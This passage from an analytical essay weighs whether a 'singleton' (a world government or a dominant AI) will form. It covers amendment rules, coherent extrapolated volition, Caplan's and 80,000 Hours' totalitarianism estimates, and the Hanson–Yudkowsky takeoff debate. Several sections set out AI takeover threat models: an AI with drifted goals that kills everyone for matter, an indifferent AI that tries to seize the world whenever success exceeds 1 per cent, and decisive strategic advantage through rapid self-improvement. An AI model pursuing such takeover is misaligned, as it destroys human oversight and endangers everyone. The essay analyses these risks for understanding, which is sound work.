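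An AI that followed the founders' intentions, and not just their words, might still preserve their prejudices. The Fourteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution, ratified in 1868, guaranteed everyone the equal protection of the laws, though many of its supporters also accepted segregated schools. In 1954 the Supreme Court used the same words to forbid school segregation. An AI faithful to the understanding of 1868 might have allowed it forever. The founders could instead tell the AI to apply their principles in the light of later moral views, as many lawyers think human judges should. But the AI would then need much of a human judge's discretion, and its rulings would be harder to predict.

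### Two amendment rules over a century

If officials, juries and judges can no longer bend the rules, people must correct mistakes by formal amendment, so the amendment rule matters much more. Suppose the founders of a world federation consider two amendment rules. Under the named-powers rule, an amendment needs the consent of five named great powers and a majority of the other countries. Under the population rule, it needs the consent of countries that together have two thirds of the world's people at the latest census. The five powers begin with half the world's people but decline over the next century.

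| | At the founding | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of humanity in the five powers | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| Share in the smallest of the five | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Can the smallest power block an amendment alone under the named-powers rule? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the five together block one under the population rule? | Yes | Yes, barely | No |

Suppose that after a century every country outside the five wants to reform the federation's taxes. These countries have 80 per cent of the world's people, so they succeed under the population rule. Under the named-powers rule, the smallest power can block the reform with only 1 per cent of the world's people. It can also demand payment for its consent, up to almost 100 if the reform is worth 100 to everyone else. The other countries cannot abolish its veto, because that would also be an amendment.

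The United Nations Charter has a similar rule, and Britain and France still hold the vetoes they received in 1945, though they have since lost their empires.

People have sometimes escaped such rules by ignoring them. Under the Articles of Confederation, all thirteen American states had to agree to an amendment. Rhode Island refused to send delegates to the convention of 1787, so the convention declared that its new constitution would take effect once nine states ratified it. After a century, human officials of the world federation might ignore the smallest power's veto in the same way. Machines that strictly enforced the text would block this as a coup, so the veto could last as long as the machines did.

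The population rule would let two thirds of humanity remove the rights of the rest, so the founders might want a higher threshold for basic rights. It would also reward countries for inflating their populations. Suppose uploads count as people, and one country has 100 million of them in a world with 9.9 billion other inhabitants. If it doubled the number of its uploads eight times by copying them, it would have 25.6 billion, or 72 per cent of the world's population, and could amend the constitution alone. The founders would therefore have to decide who counts as a person, perhaps before they knew what kinds of people there would be.

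The smaller great powers might also refuse to join under the population rule, since a country with 4 per cent of humanity could not block anything by itself. The founders could offer them vetoes that expire after 40 years. The vetoes would protect each power while its refusal could still wreck the federation, and would later end without its consent. The night-watchman plan avoids naming the major powers for a similar reason.

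The United States Constitution contains both a temporary and a lasting protection against amendment. It barred amendments against the slave trade until 1808, and it still forbids any amendment that takes away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. Each state still has two senators, although the largest state now has nearly 70 times as many people as the smallest, up from about 13 times in 1790.

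### Emigration and outside examples

Ilya Somin, an American law professor, thinks much of what restrains governments comes from outside them. *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (Somin 2017) supports free trade and largely open borders, and opposes world government for the same reasons. Somin argues that "voting with your feet" is in important ways better than voting in elections. A single ballot almost never changes the result, so most voters sensibly pay little attention to politics. But someone choosing a country to live in will probably get the one they choose, so they have good reason to study the options. If a world government became oppressive, people would have nowhere else to go.

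People would also lose the example of other countries. Somin thinks communist rule collapsed in Eastern Europe partly because people there could compare it with life in the West. Hobbes counted the same effect among the diseases of a state. He thought many of his countrymen had welcomed England's troubles because they wanted to imitate the prosperous Dutch.

Somin adds that governments compete for businesses and workers, which limits how heavily they can tax. A later version of his essay for the Cato Institute cites a proposed 15 per cent minimum tax on multinational companies. He expects many countries not to adopt it, but thinks a world government probably could impose it. Supporters of the tax would see that power as an advantage, because they think competition pushes tax rates lower than any country wants.

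A federalist can reply that a federation would still contain many different societies, so people could compare one country's policies with another's. If its constitution guaranteed free movement, someone who disliked Chile's schools or taxes could also move to Kenya, whereas today most people cannot legally settle in most countries. Somin accepts that a world government might expand foot voting in this way, but notes that many governments restrict movement even within their own borders. Bostrom agreed that emigration, foreign examples and pressure from rivals would not protect people from a bad singleton, but suggested that a good one might deliberately maintain different societies to reduce the danger.

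This reply works for the powers that member countries keep, but not for those of the federation. If federal inspectors abused their power to search laboratories, a biologist would face the same inspectors in Chile and Kenya. Federalists therefore have a strong reason to keep the list of federal powers short. A short list would also help with Somin's worry that voters would understand world politics even less well than national politics. He thinks a world government would be pointless unless it imposed uniform policies on a diverse world, but a federation could impose a uniform ban on heavy weapons and leave almost everything else alone.

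Somin doubts that the list would stay short. He points out that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, often during crises. A world federation would have no foreign wars, which have caused much of this growth, but it could still have pandemics, rebellions and financial crises.

He also argues that the largest powers can solve most global problems by agreement. The United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most greenhouse emissions, and each knows that a deal would probably collapse if it stayed out, so none can expect to benefit from the others' efforts while doing nothing. This argument is weaker for a weapon that could let one power win a contest permanently before the others could respond.

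Somin most fears a world dictatorship. It would have no nuclear-armed rivals, so it could destroy a rebellious city without risking retaliation. He supposes that a democratic world government has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, which makes the risk over a century 63 per cent. He gives the risk as 37 per cent, which is the chance of avoiding dictatorship, so his assumption supports his case more strongly than he realised.

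Dictatorships also end, and outside pressure helps to end them. Suppose each country in a multipolar order has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing its democracy, and a 2 per cent chance each year of regaining it. In the long run, about a third of countries would be dictatorships, or 1/(1 + 2). A world federation might have the same chance of losing its democracy but, without rivals or refuges, only a 0.2 per cent chance each year of regaining it. It would then be a dictatorship about 83 per cent of the time, or 1/(1 + 0.2). To lower that share to a third, its constitution would have to reduce the annual chance of losing democracy to 0.1 per cent. Even then, each dictatorship would cover the whole world and last five hundred years on average.

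Machines that enforced the constitution might make collapse that rare. But if a dictator gained control of them, perhaps through a lawful amendment, they would always obey him, and the chance of recovery could fall almost to zero.

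## Totalizing singletons, benevolent and tyrannical

A totalizing singleton might openly tell people what to do, for example by ordering a woman to work in a hospital. It might also arrange her schooling, her rent and the news she reads so that she applies for the hospital job and believes the idea was her own. No government has done either to a whole population, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes totalitarianism as an ideal type that nobody can realise perfectly. A superintelligent machine might come much closer, because it could attend to everyone at once.

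People associate total control with cruelty because the regimes that pursued it in the twentieth century killed more than 100 million civilians. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that the regimes of Stalin, Hitler and Mao were so brutal because they wanted to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. Most people didn't want to change, so the regimes threatened them, and made the threats credible by carrying them out on a huge scale. Caplan thinks only a small fraction of this brutality was needed to stay in power.

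If cruelty was mainly a tool for changing people, a regime with better tools could do without it. Caplan suggests that psychiatric drugs or genetic engineering might produce a docile population that wants to do whatever its government asks, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. A singleton can also be tyrannical without total control. The peace machine that disarms rebellious serfs decides very little, but its decisions keep them in serfdom.

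### What people would want on reflection

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes the best-known plan for a benevolent AI with authority over everything. The AI would act on what humanity would want on reflection.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is really in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions but disappoint him, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, as opposed to his decision to ask for box A. Extrapolating a volition means predicting what a person would choose if they were better placed to choose.

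Such improvements include knowing more, thinking for longer and being more the person one wishes to be. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but Fred's real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Without the hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition. The AI would also predict how people would influence one another as they matured, instead of considering each person in isolation.

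"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where these improved wishes agree strongly enough. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent. He gave no formula, but if we multiplied the number of people by the strength of their wish, ten people with a wish of strength 8 (a total of 80) would outweigh sixty people with a wish of strength 1 (a total of 60).

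The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant descendants would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill our lives with more of them. If the predictions became too uncertain, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing.

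This AI might turn out not to be totalizing. Yudkowsky hoped that it would choose a few background rules that people could learn in a reasonable time, and otherwise leave individual lives alone, but he would not program this hope into it. The AI's first task would be to work out what kind of AI, constitution or other procedure humanity would want, and to replace itself with that. Its mandate is unlimited, so the replacement could be a machine that switches itself off or one that plans everyone's day.

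### Whether the programmers impose their values

Yudkowsky denies that the programmers would impose their own values. He calls them "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He rejects plans to give an AI a short list of moral principles, partly because people care about hundreds of things and the AI would disregard whatever the list left out. A list would also preserve its writers' mistakes. If American programmers had written one in 1800, it might have protected slavery. Coherent extrapolated volition is meant to correct such mistakes by having the AI change rules that people would come to regret.

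Yudkowsky supports this with a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda's programmers are brilliant enough to build a superintelligence and sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. An outsider who advised them to adopt American values would not persuade them. They might accept only advice that they would also want an atheist American programmer to follow, such as distrusting one's present opinions, working out what one would think with more knowledge, and consulting all of humanity instead of one's own side. He concludes that he should follow this advice himself.

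The argument is persuasive against programmers who want to write in their favourite policies, but less so as a defence of the choice of procedure. Yudkowsky conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". A believer who thinks God has already revealed how people should live may object to a procedure that gives revelation weight only if people would still accept it after thinking faster and learning more. Yudkowsky would reply that if the revelation is true, better-informed people will accept it. The believer may answer that faith does not come from knowing more or thinking faster.

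Someone must also decide whose volitions count. Yudkowsky would start with the people alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. He considered giving each individual what that individual would want, but worried about infants, who have no wish of their own to become human adults. Extrapolating a baby's volition alone might turn the baby into something very strange. He thought most people would want to prevent this, and accepted that the majority would sometimes overrule individuals.

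Reflection may not improve everyone. Althaus argues in *David Althaus's Shortform* that fanatical ideologies forbid doubt, so a fanatic may not wish to become someone who would reconsider. In a pilot survey, he found that 22 per cent of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish sinners. Under Yudkowsky's procedure, other people's objections could block such a wish. But how well this protects sinners depends on how many people would still object after reflection, which nobody knows in advance.

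Before the AI took charge, the programmers could ask someone, whom Yudkowsky called the Last Judge, to look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. But he pointed out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. A judge with today's prejudices might likewise veto a better world than ours, while one who was too open-minded might approve a terrible world because it came with a clever justification.

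Yudkowsky did not want people to treat one another in this way. He wrote that we should not believe a politician who claims to be carrying out Fred's real wishes while Fred protests. Isaiah Berlin had similarly warned about rulers who ignore what people say in the name of what their "real" selves want. Yudkowsky would trust an AI further because it might predict Fred far more accurately than a politician could. But Fred would have no way to check the prediction, and would see only an authority that overruled him and told him he would agree if he were wiser.

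### Hanson's objection

Hanson thinks launching such an AI would look like an act of war because its builders would still be acting on a preference of their own. In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, he illustrated this with different ways of choosing whom to love. A man can love Suzy, kind and funny women in general, or whichever woman a panel of judges selects, and even the last of these, though very abstract, is still his love.

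Yudkowsky compared his plan to sharing a pie fairly, and replied that by Hanson's reasoning one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who wanted democracy. Another commenter questioned Washington's record, pointing out that he had crushed a rebellion by farmers who resisted the new government's taxes. Washington's case shows that a ruler can have a good claim to be fair and still have to fight people who reject his authority.

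Yudkowsky had foreseen part of this problem. His 2004 paper lists among its aims that people today should have no motive to fight over the AI's design. Whether they would fight depends on how fair the design is and whether they believe the builders. Suppose a government's present position is worth 30 to it, and attacking would stop the project but reduce that value to 25. If the government waits, its people get benefits worth 60 if the AI works as promised, and nothing if the builders are lying or make a mistake. A government that believes the promise with probability *q* expects 60*q* from waiting, so it attacks unless *q* is at least about 42 per cent. A fairer design increases the 60, but it does little to increase *q* unless outsiders can inspect it.

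Hanson observed that if an AI took two years to become supreme and the world noticed it after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered in the 2008 thread that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is "hardly unheard-of". But a secret project cannot prove its good intentions, and people who discovered it would reasonably wonder what else it was hiding. Builders who relied on fairness to prevent a war would therefore do better to work openly from the start.

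A related dispute became public in November 2026, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for a superintelligent AI. According to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), some staff at the AI company Anthropic reportedly think such systems could eventually take over some decisions, while Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against giving up control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

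Coherent extrapolated volition would not meet that standard at first. Yudkowsky expected direct votes to settle more and more questions as people became wise enough for their votes to match their volitions. Until then, the AI could overrule a vote that people would later regret, and it would also judge when they had become wise enough.

### Why totalitarian regimes softened or fell

Tyrannical total rule has precedents, and Caplan asks whether they ended because such regimes are inherently unstable or because of luck. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and, Caplan thinks, could have ruled for life if he had been less aggressive abroad.

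Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors changed course. Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. In China, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands. Mikhail Gorbachev began moderate reforms after taking office in 1985, and within seven years the Soviet Union no longer existed.

Caplan argues that totalitarianism ended because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it. He rejects the explanation that these systems failed because they made people poor, since Communist rule was very secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

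He thinks the most important reason for their change of heart was that freer societies existed alongside theirs. People in those societies were visibly richer and happier, and senior party officials could see this best. A regime could protect its future leaders from this demoralising influence by cutting itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But it would then miss new ideas and fall behind, until its neighbours could remove it at little risk to themselves.

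A world totalitarian state would escape this dilemma, since its officials would have no foreign country to admire or fall behind. It could stagnate safely, and might even prefer to, because a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against dangerous change. Caplan thinks a few totalitarian states dividing the world, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be almost as stable. The main danger would be a province breaking away and becoming free.

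This explanation fits the main cases, but there are very few of them. Caplan counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one data point. North Korea fits less well than he suggests. Its ruling family has survived two successions next to a far richer South Korea, and nobody has removed it, partly because an invasion would now risk nuclear war. So a totalitarian regime may be able to last a long time without ruling the world.

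A world regime would also lose the benefit of having a foreign enemy. When Caplan previewed his chapter on Econlib (2005), an economics website, one reader argued that a would-be world dictator would have nobody abroad to blame, whereas Hitler could blame reparations for Germany's troubles. Caplan's chapter partly supports this by citing Orwell's idea that hostile totalitarian states help one another keep up their fervour. But a regime can also find enemies at home, and most of Stalin's victims were his own citizens.

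### Technology and the problem of succession

Better surveillance would help such a regime less than people might expect. Caplan points out that the Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, without the two-way televisions Orwell imagined. The greater threat to the regime was a secret sceptic inside the party, who could say the right things for thirty years and begin reforms once he was in charge.

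Brain scans or genetic tests might help a regime identify secret sceptics who would dismantle it. Suppose the regime changes its leader every twenty years and one candidate in ten is such a sceptic. Over a thousand years there would be fifty successions, and the chance of never choosing a sceptic would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent. If a brain scan caught 95 per cent of the sceptics, about one in 180 of the remaining candidates would be a sceptic, and the chance of never choosing one in a thousand years would rise to about 76 per cent.

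Life extension would make most of these successions unnecessary. Caplan thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. A regime could also breed loyal citizens, or keep people with a genetic tendency towards critical thinking out of the party.

Technologies that could help a totalitarian government could also help its opponents. Fax machines and photocopiers spread news of the outside world behind the Iron Curtain, and parents might use genetic screening to avoid having a child like Stalin. Caplan therefore recommends leaving these tools to individuals and closely watching any government that uses them. Parents want many different things for their children, whereas a government might want every child to be obedient.

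### Caplan's 5 per cent

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He also said how learning certain facts about the future would change his estimate.

| What he learns | His estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap and accurate, and parents are free to use it as they choose | 3% |
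| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Going from many countries to one multiplies his estimate by 250, while shifting control of genetic screening from parents to governments only about triples it. The 5 per cent therefore depends mainly on how likely a world government is, and how likely it would be to turn totalitarian and stay that way.

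These figures fit poorly with the rest of Caplan's chapter. If a world government would bring a 25 per cent chance of lasting totalitarianism, and the overall chance is 5 per cent, the chance of a world government can be at most 20 per cent, because a quarter of 20 is 5. Yet he also writes that a world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means at least 50 per cent, his overall estimate should be at least 12.5 per cent. He could make his estimates consistent by raising the 5 per cent, lowering the 25 per cent, or judging a world government less likely.

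The numbers are all his own judgment, not the output of a statistical model. He based them on a handful of regimes and some guesses about politics and technology, and he openly acknowledged the guesswork. He still defended giving numbers, because two people who both call a risk "serious" may disagree enormously without noticing. The inconsistency in his own figures would have been much harder to spot if he had used only words.

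The estimate also leaves out most of the danger from AI. Bostrom had suggested to Caplan that one country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subdue the rest. Caplan found this highly implausible, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly. He expected any world government to begin democratically. Bostrom also suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan replied that once it existed, it would have at least a modest chance of becoming totalitarian, and then no free countries would be left to provide a safety valve.

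### A stepwise estimate

AI is central to a later estimate by Stephen Clare for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers. The latest version of his work, 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, covers roughly the next century and multiplies three probabilities:

- a 25 per cent chance that AI or other technologies make it technically possible for a regime to entrench itself
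- a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group then tries
- a 5 per cent chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

The product is about 0.3 per cent for one century. If the risk were the same in every century, it would add up to about 3 per cent over a thousand years, the period for which Caplan estimated 5 per cent. The two estimates roughly agree, but partly by coincidence, because Caplan was thinking mainly of a world government that decays and Clare mainly of a regime that uses AI to dominate its rivals. Someone who found both routes plausible would have reason to give a higher figure than either.

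Small changes to the probability of each step make a large difference when the probabilities are multiplied. An earlier version of Clare's estimate used 10, 3 and 1 per cent, which gave 0.003 per cent, or about 1 in 30,000. None of the newer figures looks extreme, but together they made the result about a hundred times higher. 80,000 Hours says it is pretty uncertain about all the newer figures.

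Clare gives the last step a low probability partly because he expects other countries to resist. Althaus, commenting on the earlier version, was less sure they would, because autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War. He agreed that one totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control most of humanity's future, but thought there might be a more than 1 per cent chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a significant part of it and cause enormous suffering. Such a regime would not be a singleton if free societies survived within its reach. Nor would the regime in one of Clare's scenarios, which rules a single large country for ever.

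Both estimates also leave out some tyrannical singletons. 80,000 Hours defines totalitarianism as the complete, enforced subservience of the entire population to the state. A reader of the profile's copy on an online forum, *Stable totalitarianism*, pointed out that this definition might not cover a state that gave some freedom to millions of people and enslaved or tortured the other 95 per cent of humanity. A tyrannical singleton of any kind is therefore at least as likely as a totalitarian one, and could be considerably more likely.

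### An AI that is indifferent to people

A dictator at least wants people's obedience, but a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its builders intended, might not care about people at all. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI trained to make people smile. Its builders hope for a happier world, but the AI might acquire a goal that tiny smiling faces satisfy just as well, and cover the solar system with them. It would kill everyone to use the matter in their bodies, without hating them.

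Yudkowsky thought this much more likely than a machine that oppresses people for their own good. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, robots protect people from every danger and take away their liberty. To build those robots, programmers would have to make a machine care about human safety, which is very hard, and then forget about liberty. Yudkowsky expected that programmers careless enough to forget liberty would usually also fail to make the machine care about safety.

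*What I Think, If Not Why* describes how an AI's goals might become fixed. In this scenario, researchers build an AI they do not understand well, and it starts to improve itself haphazardly. Its goals may drift until it becomes capable enough to change itself without changing them, and from then on it keeps whatever goals it has. The amount of harm depends on those goals. An AI that wanted only a thousand pictures of smiling faces might leave people most of the Earth, but one that always wanted more pictures would not.

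"Tyranny" is a poor name for an AI killing everyone. Engineers who flood a valley to make a reservoir may drown a million beetles, but they are not tyrants over the beetles, because they give them no orders and want nothing from them. An AI that killed everyone would act against people's basic interests, as a tyrannical singleton does, but only until they were dead, since nobody would then be left to live under it. It would still be totalizing in its effects, because it would determine what happened to everything within its reach.

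The difference also affects what people could do about it. Stalin needed workers, soldiers and officials, so he had some reason to keep most of them alive, and any of them might have disobeyed or outlived him. The pressures Caplan describes all worked through people like these, who envied foreign countries, lost faith, or inherited power and used it differently. An AI with its own factories and robots would not need such people, so almost everything would depend on the goals it had before it became supreme.

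Even people with good intentions could cause this outcome. Yudkowsky worried less about terrorists than about well-meaning researchers, because a technical failure would be equally deadly in either case and the researchers were more likely to build the AI first. A dictator who tried to build a machine to enforce his rule forever could make the same mistake, and would then die along with his subjects.

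His subjects might have been even worse off if he had succeeded. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism could be worse than extinction, and Althaus fears rulers who believe wrongdoers ought to suffer and who have the technology to make them suffer indefinitely. An indifferent AI would have no such belief, and would keep people alive in misery only if their misery were useful to it, for example in experiments on simulated minds.

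## Whether a singleton is likely to form

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls it an open question but thinks it more likely true than not. The hypothesis sets no date and does not require the singleton to last. It also covers machines, since they too would have originated on Earth. It would be true if a world republic formed in the year 5000 and collapsed fifty years later, or if an AI with no rival killed everyone next decade.

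Bostrom's hypothesis is much easier to accept because it says only that a singleton will form eventually. Suppose that each century a singleton has a 1 per cent chance of forming, and civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of ending before one does. The chance that a singleton ever forms is then about a half, or 1/(1 + 1). If civilisation has only a 0.2 per cent chance of ending each century, the chance rises to about 83 per cent, or 1/(1 + 0.2). Someone can therefore think a singleton very unlikely in their own lifetime and still agree with Bostrom. They would have to disagree if they expected civilisation to end first or singletons to become impossible, for example because defence became so strong that any city could hold out against the rest of the world.

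### The trend towards larger units

Bostrom's first argument is historical. People once lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now they also have regional alliances and global institutions. If this trend continues, it leads to a singleton.

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, cites Robert Carneiro's estimate that the Earth had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. The number has therefore halved about every 260 years on average. At that rate, it would reach one in about 2,000 years.

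Since 1945, however, the number of states has risen. The United Nations had 51 founding members and now has 193. Some of the newer members are old countries that joined late, such as Switzerland in 2002, but most came from the break-up of larger units, including the European empires, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Eighty years is short compared with three thousand, so this could be a temporary reversal.

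A more serious problem is that the last merger would have no outside enemy to drive it. Bands and cities often united because they had enemies, and the American states formed a stronger union in the 1780s partly because Britain and Spain still held territory on their borders. If five great powers absorbed all the other countries, each would still have four rivals, but the five would have no common enemy. Rivalry could therefore explain why 600,000 communities became 200, but it gives no reason to expect those 200 to become one.

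Global institutions such as the UN do not clearly rank above states, because they cannot overrule the strongest ones. The European Union is a better example of an authority above states, since its law overrides national law on matters such as trade. But its members have kept their own armies, and Britain left in 2020.

Bostrom also expects technology to affect whether a singleton forms. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, faster communication and AI could make one easier to create. Cryptography could make some kinds harder to create, because people could organise and trade unseen by a central authority. He does not estimate which effect will be larger.

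### Wendt's argument for a world state

The political scientist Alexander Wendt goes much further than Bostrom. He argues that a world state, meaning a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, is inevitable. He guesses that it will take 100 to 200 years, though his argument does not depend on the date.

Wendt thinks two forces push the world towards a single state. Rival states keep developing better weapons, so war becomes more destructive. People also want recognition, meaning that others accept them as having rights and do not feel free to kill them. Wendt doesn't think fear of war would be enough by itself. Nuclear deterrence can make a stand-off tolerable, as it did in the Cold War, and states that would all gain from a common authority may not trust one another enough to create it. His argument therefore also depends on people's loyalties widening, and he describes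 five stages in which this could happen.

| Stage | What states accept | Why it gives way |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | No limits on what they do to one another | Conquered peoples revolt, or equal rivals wear each other out |
| Society of states | Each other's sovereignty, though they still fight limited wars | Weapons grow deadlier, and people object to dying in these wars |
| World society | A duty to settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help the victim if a state turns aggressive |
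| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Any state can leave, rearm and take back its promise |
| World state | A common authority that can enforce these duties | Wendt expects it to last |

The world could skip stages or slip back to earlier ones. Wendt argues that even if the Axis powers had conquered the world in the 1940s, their victims would eventually have broken away or won equal standing. He thinks an empire that denies its subjects recognition is unstable because they keep struggling for it and coercing them takes a lot of resources.

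He treats the new states created since 1945 as evidence for his theory. He says that most people in 1945 lived in empires that did not recognise them as full subjects, and that they had to win independence before they could freely agree to join anything larger. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania fit this pattern, since they left the Soviet Union in 1991 and joined the European Union in 2004. But if mergers and break-ups both support the theory, it is hard to see what would count against it. A fairer test is whether most newly independent countries go on to accept an authority that can overrule them on matters of war, which so far they have not done.

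Wendt acknowledges that the great powers are the hardest case for his argument. They can mostly do as they like, so they have little to gain from a law that binds them. He expects them to give up their sovereignty anyway, because small states and terrorist groups will acquire deadlier weapons and smaller powers may federate into new rivals. But a great power could respond to these threats with better defences and closer surveillance instead.

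In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), Shannon objects that Wendt's argument both relies on human choices and neglects them, and that calling a world state inevitable distracts from the conditions that might make one possible. Wendt (2015) still defended his conclusion in a talk twelve years after the original article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls him "somewhat of an outlier" and says that practically nobody in these debates supports a coercive, centralised world government. However, this is mostly evidence about what scholars want, and a singleton could form without their support.

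Wendt could also be wrong in a way that makes Bostrom's hypothesis more likely. If machines made it cheap to police a hostile population, a world empire might last without granting its subjects recognition. Such an empire would be a singleton, though not the world state Wendt predicts.

### Technological leads

A singleton might form in four main ways: through a technological lead, through conquest or a coup, by consent after a catastrophe, or through converging values. Bostrom could be right even if none of these is likely by itself. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of producing a singleton, the chance that at least one would do so would be 59 per cent. The chances are probably not independent, since a world that found it easy to agree on values would also find it easier to consent to a common government, and this would make the total somewhat lower.

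A singleton can form through a technological lead only if the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. The size of the lead depends on both how far ahead the leader is in time and how fast the technology is improving. Suppose a rival is six months behind. If the technology's power doubles every year, the leader's version is 1.4 times as powerful as the rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's is 64 times as powerful. If it doubles every hour, a leader one day ahead has a version about 17 million times as powerful.

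Even a very large lead might not be decisive. The leader would have to turn it into a way to stop its rivals, such as by disabling their nuclear submarines, before they noticed and responded. If this required new factories, rivals might have months to spot them by satellite. Rivals might also steal the design, and if the lead consists of software, theft can erase it within hours. But a leader that did gain a decisive advantage could use it to stop others from catching up, so even a brief lead could have lasting effects.

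### The Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute

The 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson was largely about whether one AI project could gain such a lead. Yudkowsky thought it could. As Hanson summarised his view, an AI could improve its own basic design, which humans cannot do, and might go from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week. By the time anyone noticed, it might be too late to stop it.

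Yudkowsky gave a related example with uploads, which he and Hanson called "ems". The first country to produce working uploads of researchers might be only a day ahead. But if advanced nanotechnology already existed, the uploads might redesign their own hardware within a few hours and run a million times faster than a human brain. At that speed, they would do more than 2,700 years of thinking in a day.

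Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technology by how steeply they progress. If progress is smooth, nobody can pull far enough ahead to dominate, even if projects keep their discoveries secret. If it is somewhat steep, a project that keeps its discoveries secret can pull ahead, but sharing discoveries prevents this. If it has "upward cliffs", one further discovery could let a project take over even after years of sharing. He thought nanotechnology was probably somewhat steep and that AI had cliffs.

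An AI at the top of such a cliff would also have a motive to take over the world. Yudkowsky supposed that an AI with no concern for people would value trading with the world at 10 and taking it over at 1,000. If a failed attempt were worth nothing to it, it would try whenever its chance of success was above 1 per cent.

Hanson found it hardest to believe that an AI could double its abilities in an hour. That would be far faster than past trends suggested, and faster than other AI researchers he had talked to expected. Without that speed, rival teams would have time to react. He also doubted that one measure of "smarts" could capture most of what different AIs can do. He wanted "a damn good additional argument" for thinking that AI was far more likely than any previous technology to produce a single winner.

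James Miller, a commenter, suggested that Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different periods. Hanson was describing the years after the first uploads, when he expected many groups to compete, while Yudkowsky was describing what would happen once an AI could rapidly improve itself. Both could be right if a long time separated these events.

### Evidence from 2026

No company's released AI models are clearly pulling ahead. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, with Google close behind. In November the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were again about level at the top. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two and four other models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research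 organisation that runs the index. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

A single score can hide differences, as Hanson suspected. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that an earlier OpenAI model set a record in mathematics but trailed an Anthropic model at software engineering. An advantage in software might matter more for building the next AI. Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, score about as well in cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. A leader in cybersecurity is therefore about half a year ahead of anyone with enough computers.

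The evidence from inside Anthropic is less reassuring. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speed-up over the next year. The estimated pace is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

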